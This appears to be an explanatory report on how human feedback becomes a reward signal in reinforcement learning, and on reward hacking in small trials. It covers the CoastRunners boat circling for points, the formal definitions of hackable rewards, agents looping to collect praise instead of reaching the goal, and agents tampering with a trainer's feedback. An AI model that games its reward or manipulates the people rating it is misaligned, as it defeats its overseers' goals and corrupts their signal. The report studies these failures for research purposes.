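# Reward hacking and adversarial feedback when people train an agent in small trials

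## How a person's feedback becomes a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. In human-in-the-loop reward shaping, people supply or adjust the agent's reward while it learns. A person watches the agent act and presses a button for praise or criticism, or picks the better of two recordings of its behaviour. Software turns these responses into numbers, and a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to raise them. Researchers have used the method to teach agents to play Tetris and robots to follow a ball, and Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, count ChatGPT among its products.

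Human feedback is useful for training because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a rule for it. However, the algorithm may increase the reward without improving the behaviour. How this happens depends on how the feedback enters the learning, which it can do in several ways. This report calls a person who gives live reward or punishment a trainer, and a person who scores or compares an agent's outputs or recorded behaviour a rater. Participant covers both, along with anyone who only uses the agent during a trial.

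### States, actions and returns

An agent is in the centre of a three-by-three grid, with a goal in the top right corner. The cell it occupies is the state, and a move up, down, left or right is an action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be probabilistic, such as "up nine times in ten". After each action the agent receives a single number, called the reward. Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses a grid like this and gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal.

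Reinforcement learning does not maximise the reward of one step. It maximises the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the agent in the centre gets a return of −2 by going up and then right, and −4 by going left, up, and then along the top row. The shorter route has the higher return, so this reward matches the aim of getting to the goal quickly. With γ = 0.9, the returns are −1.9 and about −3.4, in the same order. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so every move has a return of −1, whether it is good or bad.

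Between those extremes, γ sets how far into the future rewards still affect what the agent learns. At γ = 0.9, a reward 22 steps away counts for about a tenth of its value, while at 0.99 it takes about 229 steps to shrink that much. Changing γ can also change which behavior is best. In Knox's example, an agent can go around either of two loops, one giving a reward of 1 immediately and the other giving a reward of 2 one step later. The first loop is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5.

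V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both change when the policy changes.

### Adding a number to the task's own reward

"Shaping" came into the field from animal training, where it meant rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour that the trainer is after. In reinforcement learning, as Knox and Stone (2010), in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, point out, the word more often has a narrower sense, in which the extra signal and the environment's reward become one signal. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, write this as R′ = R + F, where R is the task's reward and F the addition. A designer may write F in advance as a hint. When a person supplies it live, Poole and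 Lee give the sum as

r′ = r + βh

where h is the person's number and β sets how much it counts. Suppose that the trainer in the nine-cell grid gives +1 for a move towards the goal and that β is 2. The move now earns −1 + 2 = +1, and the shortest route from the centre returns +2 where it used to return −2. Some systems go further and drop r, so that h is the only reward.

This is the simplest method, but it demands a lot of the trainer. The trainer's numbers have to be on the same scale as the task's reward and keep the same meaning from one minute to the next. They also have to make sense when an algorithm adds them up over a long future, and someone who presses "good" after a sensible move is seldom thinking about that total. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, observe that a trainer whose feedback serves as reward must take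 care not to leave exploits in it. One such exploit is the positive circuit, a loop of behaviour that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain of reward. Potential-based shaping, one mathematical form of F, rules it out.

Adding the two numbers together also hides whether a rising total comes from better performance on the task or from more praise. Knox recommends keeping the shaping reward in a separate function and plotting both returns. Few researchers do this. Knox and his co-workers fully characterised eight published reward functions for automated driving that included shaping, and none came with an explicit account of which part was shaping and which was the true reward.

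### Fitting a model of the trainer

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, took another route. Their agent learns to predict the trainer's reward and then picks the action with the highest prediction. In the notation of Poole and Lee, if H is the feedback that arrives and ĥ(s, a) the predicted feedback, the program computes the error

δ = H − ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts ĥ to make the squared error smaller, as in any regression. The policy is then to choose, in each state, the action a for which ĥ(s, a) is largest. There is no sum over the future, which amounts to setting γ = 0. On Tetris, TAMER agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game. Knox and Stone put that at ten times the speed of the best agents learning without a person.

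The agent in the nine-cell grid could learn nothing with γ = 0 and the task's own reward of −1 per step. TAMER can learn with γ = 0, but only because the trainer considers the later consequences of each action. When a person praises the step up from the centre, the praise has to take into account where the step leads. The method therefore treats feedback as a complete judgment of the action that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

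Turning feedback into a reward signal also requires guessing which action the person meant. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and by then a fast agent has taken other actions. TAMER divides each piece of feedback among recent actions according to the probability that it was meant for each. If a robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, a 0.6-second window covers about eighteen decisions, so one button press is only weak evidence about each of them.

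### Feedback as a comparison with the current policy

MacGlashan and colleagues doubted that people judge an action in isolation. To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid by the shortest path that avoided certain cells. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. The dog followed a fixed script. It performed at the announced level for two rounds and always took the "alright" path in the third, so every worker judged the same first step in that round. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median response to that step was +24 from workers who had seen a bad dog, −23.5 from those who had seen an alright one and −18 from those who had seen a good one.

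The main finding is the change in sign, which was statistically significant between the bad dog and each of the others. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 points, and the average for the bad dog was only 9.8. The instructions had also set the workers' expectations before training began. Even so, workers praised or blamed the same action depending on the dog's earlier behavior, which a TAMER model cannot represent.

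The algorithm that the same team built on this result is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats the trainer's feedback f as an estimate of the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the nine-cell grid, suppose that the agent always steps left from the centre and takes the best route from everywhere else. Then V is −4, stepping up is worth −2, and the advantage of stepping up is +2. Once the agent always steps up, V is −2 and the same action has an advantage of 0. Praise that dries up as the agent improves is then correct feedback. The update is

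Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where θ are the numbers that define the policy, α is the step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in θ that makes the action more probable. Positive feedback makes the action likelier, negative feedback less likely, and silence changes nothing. If f really equals the advantage on average, the process converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

A test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, showed how much the choice of method matters. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when a ball was in view, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder, and then showed it both objects. The robot stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once more for that. Under TAMER, it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so the regression lowered its estimate for staying still until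 driving forward scored higher. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still. But COACH requires the trainer to know roughly what the agent's policy is, and the only way to know is to watch. A trainer who looks away or joins late compares the action with a policy that the agent no longer has.

### Labels for right and wrong

A person's "good" can also be a label, a claim that the action was right, with no magnitude. Learning from such labels is usually called policy shaping, because the feedback changes the policy directly without being converted into a reward. Poole and Lee use the term more broadly, for any method that alters the policy, including COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues describe Griffith and colleagues' 2013 method, also called policy shaping, as treating feedback as probabilistic evidence about a policy.

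The arithmetic follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence. Suppose that each label is correct with probability C, that mistakes are independent, and that the odds were even beforehand. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Then

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C, the assumed chance that a label is correct, is 0.8, then one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right. Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give 0.94. The agent can then favour actions that are more likely to be right. In a variant that Poole and Lee call control sharing, the agent follows the policy derived from the person's feedback for a fixed share of the time and its own policy otherwise.

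Labels avoid the problem of scale, and repeated praise does not add up to a total that the agent would try to maximise. However, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that the user has to know a nearly optimal policy. The assumption that mistakes are independent is also hard to meet. A trainer who has misread the instructions will mislabel the same action every time, and after three such labels the formula gives the wrong action a 98 per cent probability of being right. The value of C is usually a guess too, and it is below one half for a person who means to mislead.

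### Comparisons

Asking for numbers or verdicts is often asking too much, and a rater who cannot say how good a piece of behaviour is may still be able to say which of two is better. Poole and Lee set out the approach that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The rater sees two short clips of the agent, A and B, and picks one. The program looks for a reward function ĥ under which the picks were likely, using the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. If S(A) is the sum of ĥ over the steps of clip A, then

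P(A preferred to B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B))

If the two clips have equal sums, the model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. If one clip's sum is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, its probability is 0.95. Fitting adjusts ĥ to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice, with a tie counted as half a choice for each clip. The result is a reward model, a function that predicts what feedback a behaviour would get. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the predicted feedback over the long run.

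Under this formula, a rater's choices depend only on the total reward in each clip, and errors become rarer as the difference between the totals grows. Using one model for several raters means assuming they all share the same ĥ. The formula does not account for a rater who is tired or who judges a clip by its last second.

Comparisons between two equally long clips also don't determine whether a constant should be added to the reward at every step, because it would change both totals by the same amount. A reward of −1 per step therefore fits the person's choices as well as a reward of +1. In a task that ends at a goal, though, the agent does best by finishing soon under the first reward and by never finishing under the second. Knox makes the general point that adding a constant to a reward function preserves the best policies only where all possible runs from a state have the same length.

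And the method needs many answers. Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons, which is a great deal to ask of ten volunteers.

### Reward hacking

All of these methods produce a proxy reward, a training signal that stands in for the intended goal of the people running the trial. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the intended goal. "Goal hacking" is an informal name for the same thing.

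The standard example of reward hacking involves no human feedback. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players see finishing the race as the goal, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. One remedy OpenAI considered was a very small amount of evaluative feedback from a person. That may well have worked for the boat, since anyone watching would have seen it circling, but the feedback would still have been a proxy for the intended goal, as the score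 was.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the intended reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the reward people wanted are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less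 to the owner.

The main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the weights in two such sums point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. A proxy built from a few people's button presses will hardly ever match the goal exactly, so it will almost always be hackable.

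An agent won't necessarily hack a reward that can be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts a harmful change that no learning algorithm would come across. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. For finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist.

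*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a test closer to practice. The proxy and the true reward must correlate over the situations that arise under a reasonable base policy. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy then yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy. An experimenter can check this with an independent measure of the goal, but the result depends on the base policy. A boat that circles a lagoon does worse than an ordinary player but perhaps no worse than a boat steered at random, so it might not count as hacking if the base policy is random. Many agents in small trials start out close to random.

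Writers also use different terms. The paper by Skalse and colleagues appears in the conference proceedings as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, and other writers reserve "gaming" for exploiting a signal and "tampering" for corrupting the process that generates it.

### Where the signal can fail, and why numbers matter

When people give the feedback, the reward signal can fail in three ways. The agent may game honest feedback, collecting praise for behaviour that does not serve the goal. It may tamper with the source of the feedback, which in textbook cases is a sensor or a memory register but here is a person, whose view of the task, mood or willingness to keep rating can change under the agent's influence. Or the feedback may be false from the start, because a participant answers carelessly or means to mislead. In that case the agent may learn exactly what it was taught without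 hacking anything, and the fault is in the feedback. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and gaming imprecise. Distinguishing the three failures is still useful to someone running a trial, because better instructions may fix careless answers but will not stop an agent from exploiting honest ones.

A small trial is a study in which an agent learns from a handful to a few hundred people. Sessions can be short. For the Tetris experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) told trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. In the TurtleBot study, a co-author of the paper did all the training. The study is good evidence that COACH can learn from an expert who understands it, but only weak evidence that it can learn from other people.

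Suppose each participant gives one rating between −1 and +1 and the agent learns from the average. A participant who switches from one end of the scale to the other moves that average by 2/n, where n is the number of participants. That is 0.4 with five people, enough to turn a slightly positive average negative, but only 0.004 with five hundred. Individual influence is usually more uneven in live training, because people can give different amounts of feedback and the person who presses most often supplies most of the data. A fitted reward model then applies each response to similar situations that no one rated, so one person's unusual rating in one part of the grid can determine the predicted reward in the cells around it.

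## Agents that collect praise in a loop and never finish the task

A trainer can judge every step correctly and still teach an agent to avoid the goal. Tasks with a goal to reach are usually episodic, so reaching it ends the attempt and stops the rewards. If the trainer's feedback contains a positive circuit, a loop with more praise than punishment, the agent adds to its return with every lap and gives up the reward from further laps if it finishes. Designers of hand-written reward functions had already encountered such loops when Knox and Stone linked them to human feedback in their 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

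### What a lap is worth

Suppose that a loop pays 0.5 a step on average. An agent that never leaves it has a return of

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 it grows without limit. Now put the goal one step away and let the trainer give 10 for reaching it. Going in is worth 10, so the agent does better by circling whenever 0.5/(1 − γ) is more than 10, that is, whenever γ exceeds 0.95.

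The agent will keep circling forever rather than eventually go to the goal. At γ = 0.99, delaying a goal reward of 10 by one step reduces its value by 0.1, while the step spent in the loop adds 0.5. The same comparison holds at every step, and only a goal reward above 50 would change the result. In Knox and Stone's grid experiments, each key press counted as +1 or −1 and a step lasted about 0.8 seconds, so a trainer would have had to press the key more than fifty times for a single step to give that reward.

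An agent can gain from repeating a loop only if praise outweighs punishment somewhere in it, and people tend to give more praise than punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal, whose 2008 experiments Knox and Stone cite, found that 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people from earlier experiments. Of these people, 27 had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 had worked on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to accelerate back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five of the 46 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

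### One set of feedback, many discount factors

Knox and Stone used the training logs of the 19 mountain-car trainers to fit a reward model to each person's feedback, then froze the models. A reinforcement learning algorithm learned from each model at 15 values of γ between 0 and 1, with 4,000 attempts at each value. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car using up its 400 steps every time. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. This was reward hacking, because with every model the car collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the cars that had learned from five of the models at γ = 1, and each was going round in a circuit.

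At γ = 1 the cars often did well at first, but after a varying number of attempts their performance dropped quickly to the minimum. A small trial with short sessions could easily end before the drop.

The frozen models can't show whether people would keep praising a car that circled to collect praise. The 19 people had been training TAMER agents, which choose actions based only on the next reward, and they never saw a car do this. Someone who did might stop praising it.

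### Trainers who could respond

Knox and Stone tested this with workers on Mechanical Turk. They recruited ten people for each of five discount factors and kept the data from 42 of them. Each person trained a simulated robot to find water in a walled grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. The session ended when the robot reached the water five times or after 300 steps. This time the robot acted using the chosen discount factor, γ, during training, so trainers could see how it responded and adjust their feedback.

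Success still fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Trainers did adapt their feedback, since everyone with a γ = 0 robot gave more reward than punishment, while most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported, "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

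Adapting was seldom enough to prevent these loops. Knox and Stone searched the 42 fitted reward models for loops with a net gain and found at least one in 35 of them. Even among the people who had mostly punished, half had left such a loop. At each discount factor, the robots whose ratio of praise to punishment was above a single cut-off never reached the water, while the others did.

That last pattern needs careful interpretation because the ratio depends partly on the robot's behavior. Knox and Stone suspect that a high γ makes generous trainers fail and also pushes the others to be stricter. The comparison between discount factors is safer because trainers were randomly assigned to robots, but each group had only seven to ten people.

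### Praise as a message

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) offered an explanation that does not depend on generosity. Participants trained a virtual dog in a yard of three by three tiles. A path runs from the dog's starting point at the bottom left, up the left side and along the top to the house at the top right. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog must keep out of. The feedback scale ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

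Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as right. From the tile next to the house, the dog can step down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1), returning to where it started. This loop gives a total reward of 2 over four steps, or 0.5 per step. Entering the house gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. If the discount factor γ is above about 0.74, a dog that maximises its return will keep repeating the loop instead of entering the house, even though the trainer judged every step correctly.

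Real participants' ratings followed much the same pattern. Ho and colleagues showed 39 people 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every move in the yard. They added up each person's ratings around the outer loop, which passes through two garden tiles. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39. Of the participants, 92 per cent said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they had not simply assumed that a scolding hurts more than praise pleases.

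Only one person gave feedback that would have suited a reward-maximising dog. Seventeen marked each step as right or wrong for the task. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking, which Ho and colleagues call state training. With that kind of trainer, the dog can earn praise by walking back and forth on the path, without entering the garden.

People who judge 24 unconnected dogs never see a loop, so in another experiment 37 people trained what they believed was one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved until it made no mistakes on days six and seven, then walked the outer loop on day eight. The total feedback for that walk was lower, averaging +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave a positive total. Some of the drop came from people rewarding correct steps less as the dog improved.

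One bad day after two perfect ones is a mild test, and it doesn't show whether people would keep rewarding an agent for lap after lap. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a stronger case from the same line of work. Some dogs ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and turned back along the path to collect more rewards. Participants kept rewarding the intermediate steps in a way the dogs could exploit.

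Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate. A trainer gives a dog a treat to signal that the step was right, and expects the dog to work out what is wanted. The 2017 paper distinguishes the reward for a single experience from the value of an action, which also includes what the action leads to. If praise for a step towards the house is a comment on the step's value, then an algorithm that adds up such comments counts future rewards twice. The paper's example is a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. Stepping away from the button also becomes valuable, because it allows the bird to approach again.

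One worry is that the scale mixed ordinary rewards, such as a biscuit, with messages, such as "Bad dog." *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested the two kinds of feedback separately with 80 new participants. Half could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half could give only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group. Loops were judged by the participants' own answers about what a dog would prefer.

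In the 2019 article, the 39 people who judged single steps gave an average rating of −0.03 over all moves. They were not generous as a group, yet a return-maximising dog with γ = 0.99 would have found a loop in the feedback of 38 of them. It is therefore doubtful that asking trainers to praise less would solve the problem. The average also suggests another source for the lopsided totals that Knox and Stone found, because a learning agent takes more and more right steps and will earn more praise even from an even-handed trainer. This can't fully explain the totals, though, because trainers with hopeless Tetris agents still gave praise when there was little to praise.

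An agent's appearance may also affect how much praise people give it. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people give feedback on recordings of a robot arm whose screen showed either a large-eyed "cute" face or a plainer one. The ratio of positive to negative feedback averaged 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one. This is only weak evidence, given the small sample and a one-tailed p of 0.061.

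### A reward that no loop can exploit

Potential-based shaping, the form of extra reward that creates no profitable loops, goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, which both research groups cite. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a step from s to s′ pays the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Take γ = 1 and a loop that runs from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ back to s₀. The payments are

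(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms add up to zero. The same is true of a loop of any length, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height.

With γ below 1, the payment at each step also carries its discount, and what is left after n steps is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the agent wanders forever, and it is zero when the agent reaches the goal, provided that the designer has given the goal a potential of zero. Either way, F adds −Φ(s₀) to the agent's return, whatever the agent does in between. This amount is the same for every policy from a given start, so F cannot change which policy is best.

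Raw praise doesn't have this form. In the dog yard, three of the lap's four steps earn +1, so the step down into the garden would have to earn −3 for the lap to sum to zero. The participants' scale stopped at −1, so they could have balanced the lap only by cutting their praise to a third of full strength. Someone who is judging steps one at a time has no reason to do that. State trainers reward the dog for arriving on the path and don't penalize it for leaving, which amounts to giving Φ(s′) without subtracting Φ(s).

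The potential must also depend only on the state. But MacGlashan and colleagues found that people praised or blamed the same step depending on how the dog had done before, so even a loop in which praise and blame cancelled out early in training could earn net praise later.

A designer could avoid this by asking people to score situations instead of steps and computing F from the scores. The agent would then gain nothing by looping. But since F adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, the agent cannot learn the task from F alone and would need another reward that defines the goal. Potential-based shaping is thus a safe way to add hints to a task reward, but it does not help where human feedback is the only reward.

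### Agents that look only one step ahead

The simplest remedy is to lower the discount factor, γ, so that the agent gives less weight to praise from future laps of the loop. At γ = 0 it gives that praise no weight. Most researchers were already using lower values before anyone explained why. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from earlier work on human reward, some by writing to the researchers, and found values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas work with hand-written rewards rarely goes below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its full value.

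The trainer then has to do all the looking ahead, as with TAMER. The reward model can record the best step in each place but not the goal those steps serve, and Knox and Stone describe the trainer as forced to micromanage. A short-sighted agent can also circle by accident if the most praised steps in each cell happen to form a loop. With a state trainer, a step backwards along the path earns as much as a step forwards, so the dog has no incentive to reach the house.

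Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for users' generosity with praise in a TAMER agent. Their program scores how well the user's feedback fits the task and, when the score falls too low, randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In a small grid game, this did better than plain TAMER when half or two thirds of the feedback was positive. However, the program scores the feedback against the environment's own reward, so it can't be used when people supply the only reward. If the environment does have a reward, that reward could train the agent directly.

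### Tasks that start again at the goal

Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried removing the task's ending instead. The article reports six experiments, including the two on episodic tasks from 2012. It also includes material from Knox and Stone (2013), *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, so the three publications should not count as independent confirmations.

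In the new version of the grid task, a robot that reached the water returned to the start and kept collecting reward, so reaching the water led to more praise. In the dog yard, a dog that starts again after entering the house earns 1 per step by going home repeatedly, more than the 0.5 per step from the garden loop. With 107 trainers, the success rate was about the same at every γ below 1 and highest at 0.99, where the episodic robots had mostly failed.

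Robots with high discount factors (γ) had also learned more. Knox and Stone took the robots that had reached the water five times and started them from ten cells off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the route two cells short of the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, against one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A designer who sets γ to 0 gives up this extra learning. The comparison covers only robots that had already succeeded, and robots with different discount factors may have seen different parts of the grid during training.

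The method worked because the program recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. That is impossible in a large task, where most algorithms update mainly the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone used a planner that works this way in the restarting grid, the median robot took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the thorough planner. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Every cell starts with a value of zero, so cells where the robot has been praised look better than cells it has never seen, and it keeps going back to them. The trainer can't praise steps near the water that the robot never takes. With this planner, restarting at the goal brought no clear gain.

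Results for the frozen mountain-car models were more mixed. Letting the task restart improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9.

The last of the six experiments added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. In the original grid, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because a robot that only loses reward tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. Once the pit is added, the robot heads there instead. Knox and Stone had rejected all-negative reward as a general remedy because it works only if every possible ending is good.

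Fifty-nine people trained these robots at γ = 0.99. The thorough planner did best when the task restarted, but in the episodic version it did worse than the planner that updated only nearby cells (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think this is because the weaker planner was less likely to find the profitable loops. If they are right, a trial that goes well with a weak learning algorithm is poor evidence that the same feedback will be safe with a stronger one.

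Restarting helps only if the route to the goal earns more reward per step than any loop. If a state trainer gives +1 for every step onto a path tile, the agent earns the same reward per step for pacing up and down the path as for going home.

### Feedback read as advice

If trainers are sending messages, an agent could be built to interpret them. The learner in Ho and colleagues' 2019 article applies Bayes' rule to the trainer's responses, as policy shaping does, but uses it to infer the trainer's whole intended policy. From four praised steps and two scolded ones around the yard, it infers which steps are right and which are wrong, and it has no total reward to maximise. COACH also avoids adding up praise as reward. The 2019 experiments included live training of both signal-reading and reward-maximising learners, and Ho and colleagues report that trainers showed a strong bias towards communicative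 feedback throughout.

An agent that reads feedback as advice on single steps can't do better than the advice. It tries to learn the policy the trainer has in mind, whereas a far-sighted agent that has learned the goal might find a route the trainer didn't know. It must also guess correctly what a treat means. Nearly half of the participants who judged single steps gave treats for being on the path, and Ho and colleagues concede that their model doesn't fully explain this. They suggest that these trainers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A learner that takes each treat to mean "this was the right step" would conclude from their feedback that walking away from the house is also right.

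## Feedback that fades, drifts or comes mostly from one person

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward for a given action in a given state stays the same throughout training. People break this assumption even when their feedback is honest. They get bored or stop giving feedback once they are satisfied, and their view of an action depends on what the agent did before. When several people train one agent, they also differ in what they like and how much effort they put in.

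### Cobot's five months in a chat room

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to chat. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty users (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). At first it only responded when users approached it, for instance by telling them whom they talked to most. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) reports on a trial from 10 May to 10 October 2000 in which the agent also acted unprompted and learned what to do from users' reactions.

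Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up a topic, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users, or start a "roll call", a word game in which someone announces a feeling and everyone who shares it joins in. Users could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker feedback. It credited all feedback to the most recent of the nine actions. Since Cobot also answered questions between these actions, a hug for a good answer could be counted as a reward for an earlier roll call.

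Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Average reward normally rises when reinforcement learning is working, but Cobot's fell over the five months. The total amount of feedback, rewards and punishments combined, also fell.

The decline also appeared in two users whose preferences Cobot had clearly learned. User M favoured roll calls, and the policy for M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for a random choice. User S preferred comments on the room, and the policy for S chose those with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct actions or punish occasional mistakes. They also believe tastes drifted, because LambdaMOO users valued novelty and could come to find a popular feature irritating, but they concede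 that this is hard to quantify.

Users give less feedback both when they are satisfied and when they are bored, so the researchers couldn't tell from the logs which had happened. They checked whether each learned policy matched the user's feedback instead of measuring average reward. A close match shows that the algorithm fitted the feedback, but M may have been tired of roll calls by October. The researchers would have needed a separate measure to find out, such as asking M.

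### A separate value function for each user

Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 or fewer feedback events, and 15 gave 50 or more. User M gave 594, less than half of the total, and responded to nearly a fifth of all actions that received feedback.

The designers had expected a few people to do most of the training. They therefore had Cobot learn a separate value function, an estimate of future reward, from each user's feedback alone, and choose its actions from a mixture of the policies of the users present. Suppose that the mixture gives everyone equal weight, and that M is in the room with nine people whose policies are random. The probability of a roll call is then

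0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30

which is only slightly above the 0.22 without M. If one function had been fitted to everyone's feedback, M's 594 responses could have set the policy for the whole room, even when M was away.

Isbell and colleagues had two other reasons for not using one shared function for all users. First, users had different personalities, and with a shared function Cobot would have had to learn from the data that it mattered who was present. With about 250 users, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations, and Cobot received fewer than 700 feedback events a month. Second, learning had to be fast, because users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect.

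However, separate functions don't share data. Twenty responses spread over nine actions come to about two per action, and for the vast majority of users the learned policy stayed close to random. Robust pooling also limits one person's weight, but lets the agent learn from everyone's feedback together. No pooling rule can remove a real conflict between users, though. User O disliked repeated roll calls, while User M wanted roll calls whatever else was going on.

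Punishment was also a slow way to stop Cobot from being a nuisance, so the designers added direct commands. Any user could silence Cobot for a random length of time, during which it could whisper but not speak aloud to anyone. Its owners and certain regulars could make it ignore a particular player, such as someone who flooded the room by querying it repeatedly. Users could also opt out, but only of Cobot's social statistics. Cobot still responded to them, and they could still see its remarks in the room.

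### Praise that depends on how good the agent already is

In a virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers praised a step when it followed bad behaviour and blamed the dog for the same step when it followed better behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that feedback could fade because trainers get tired, but tiredness would only reduce praise, not turn it into blame.

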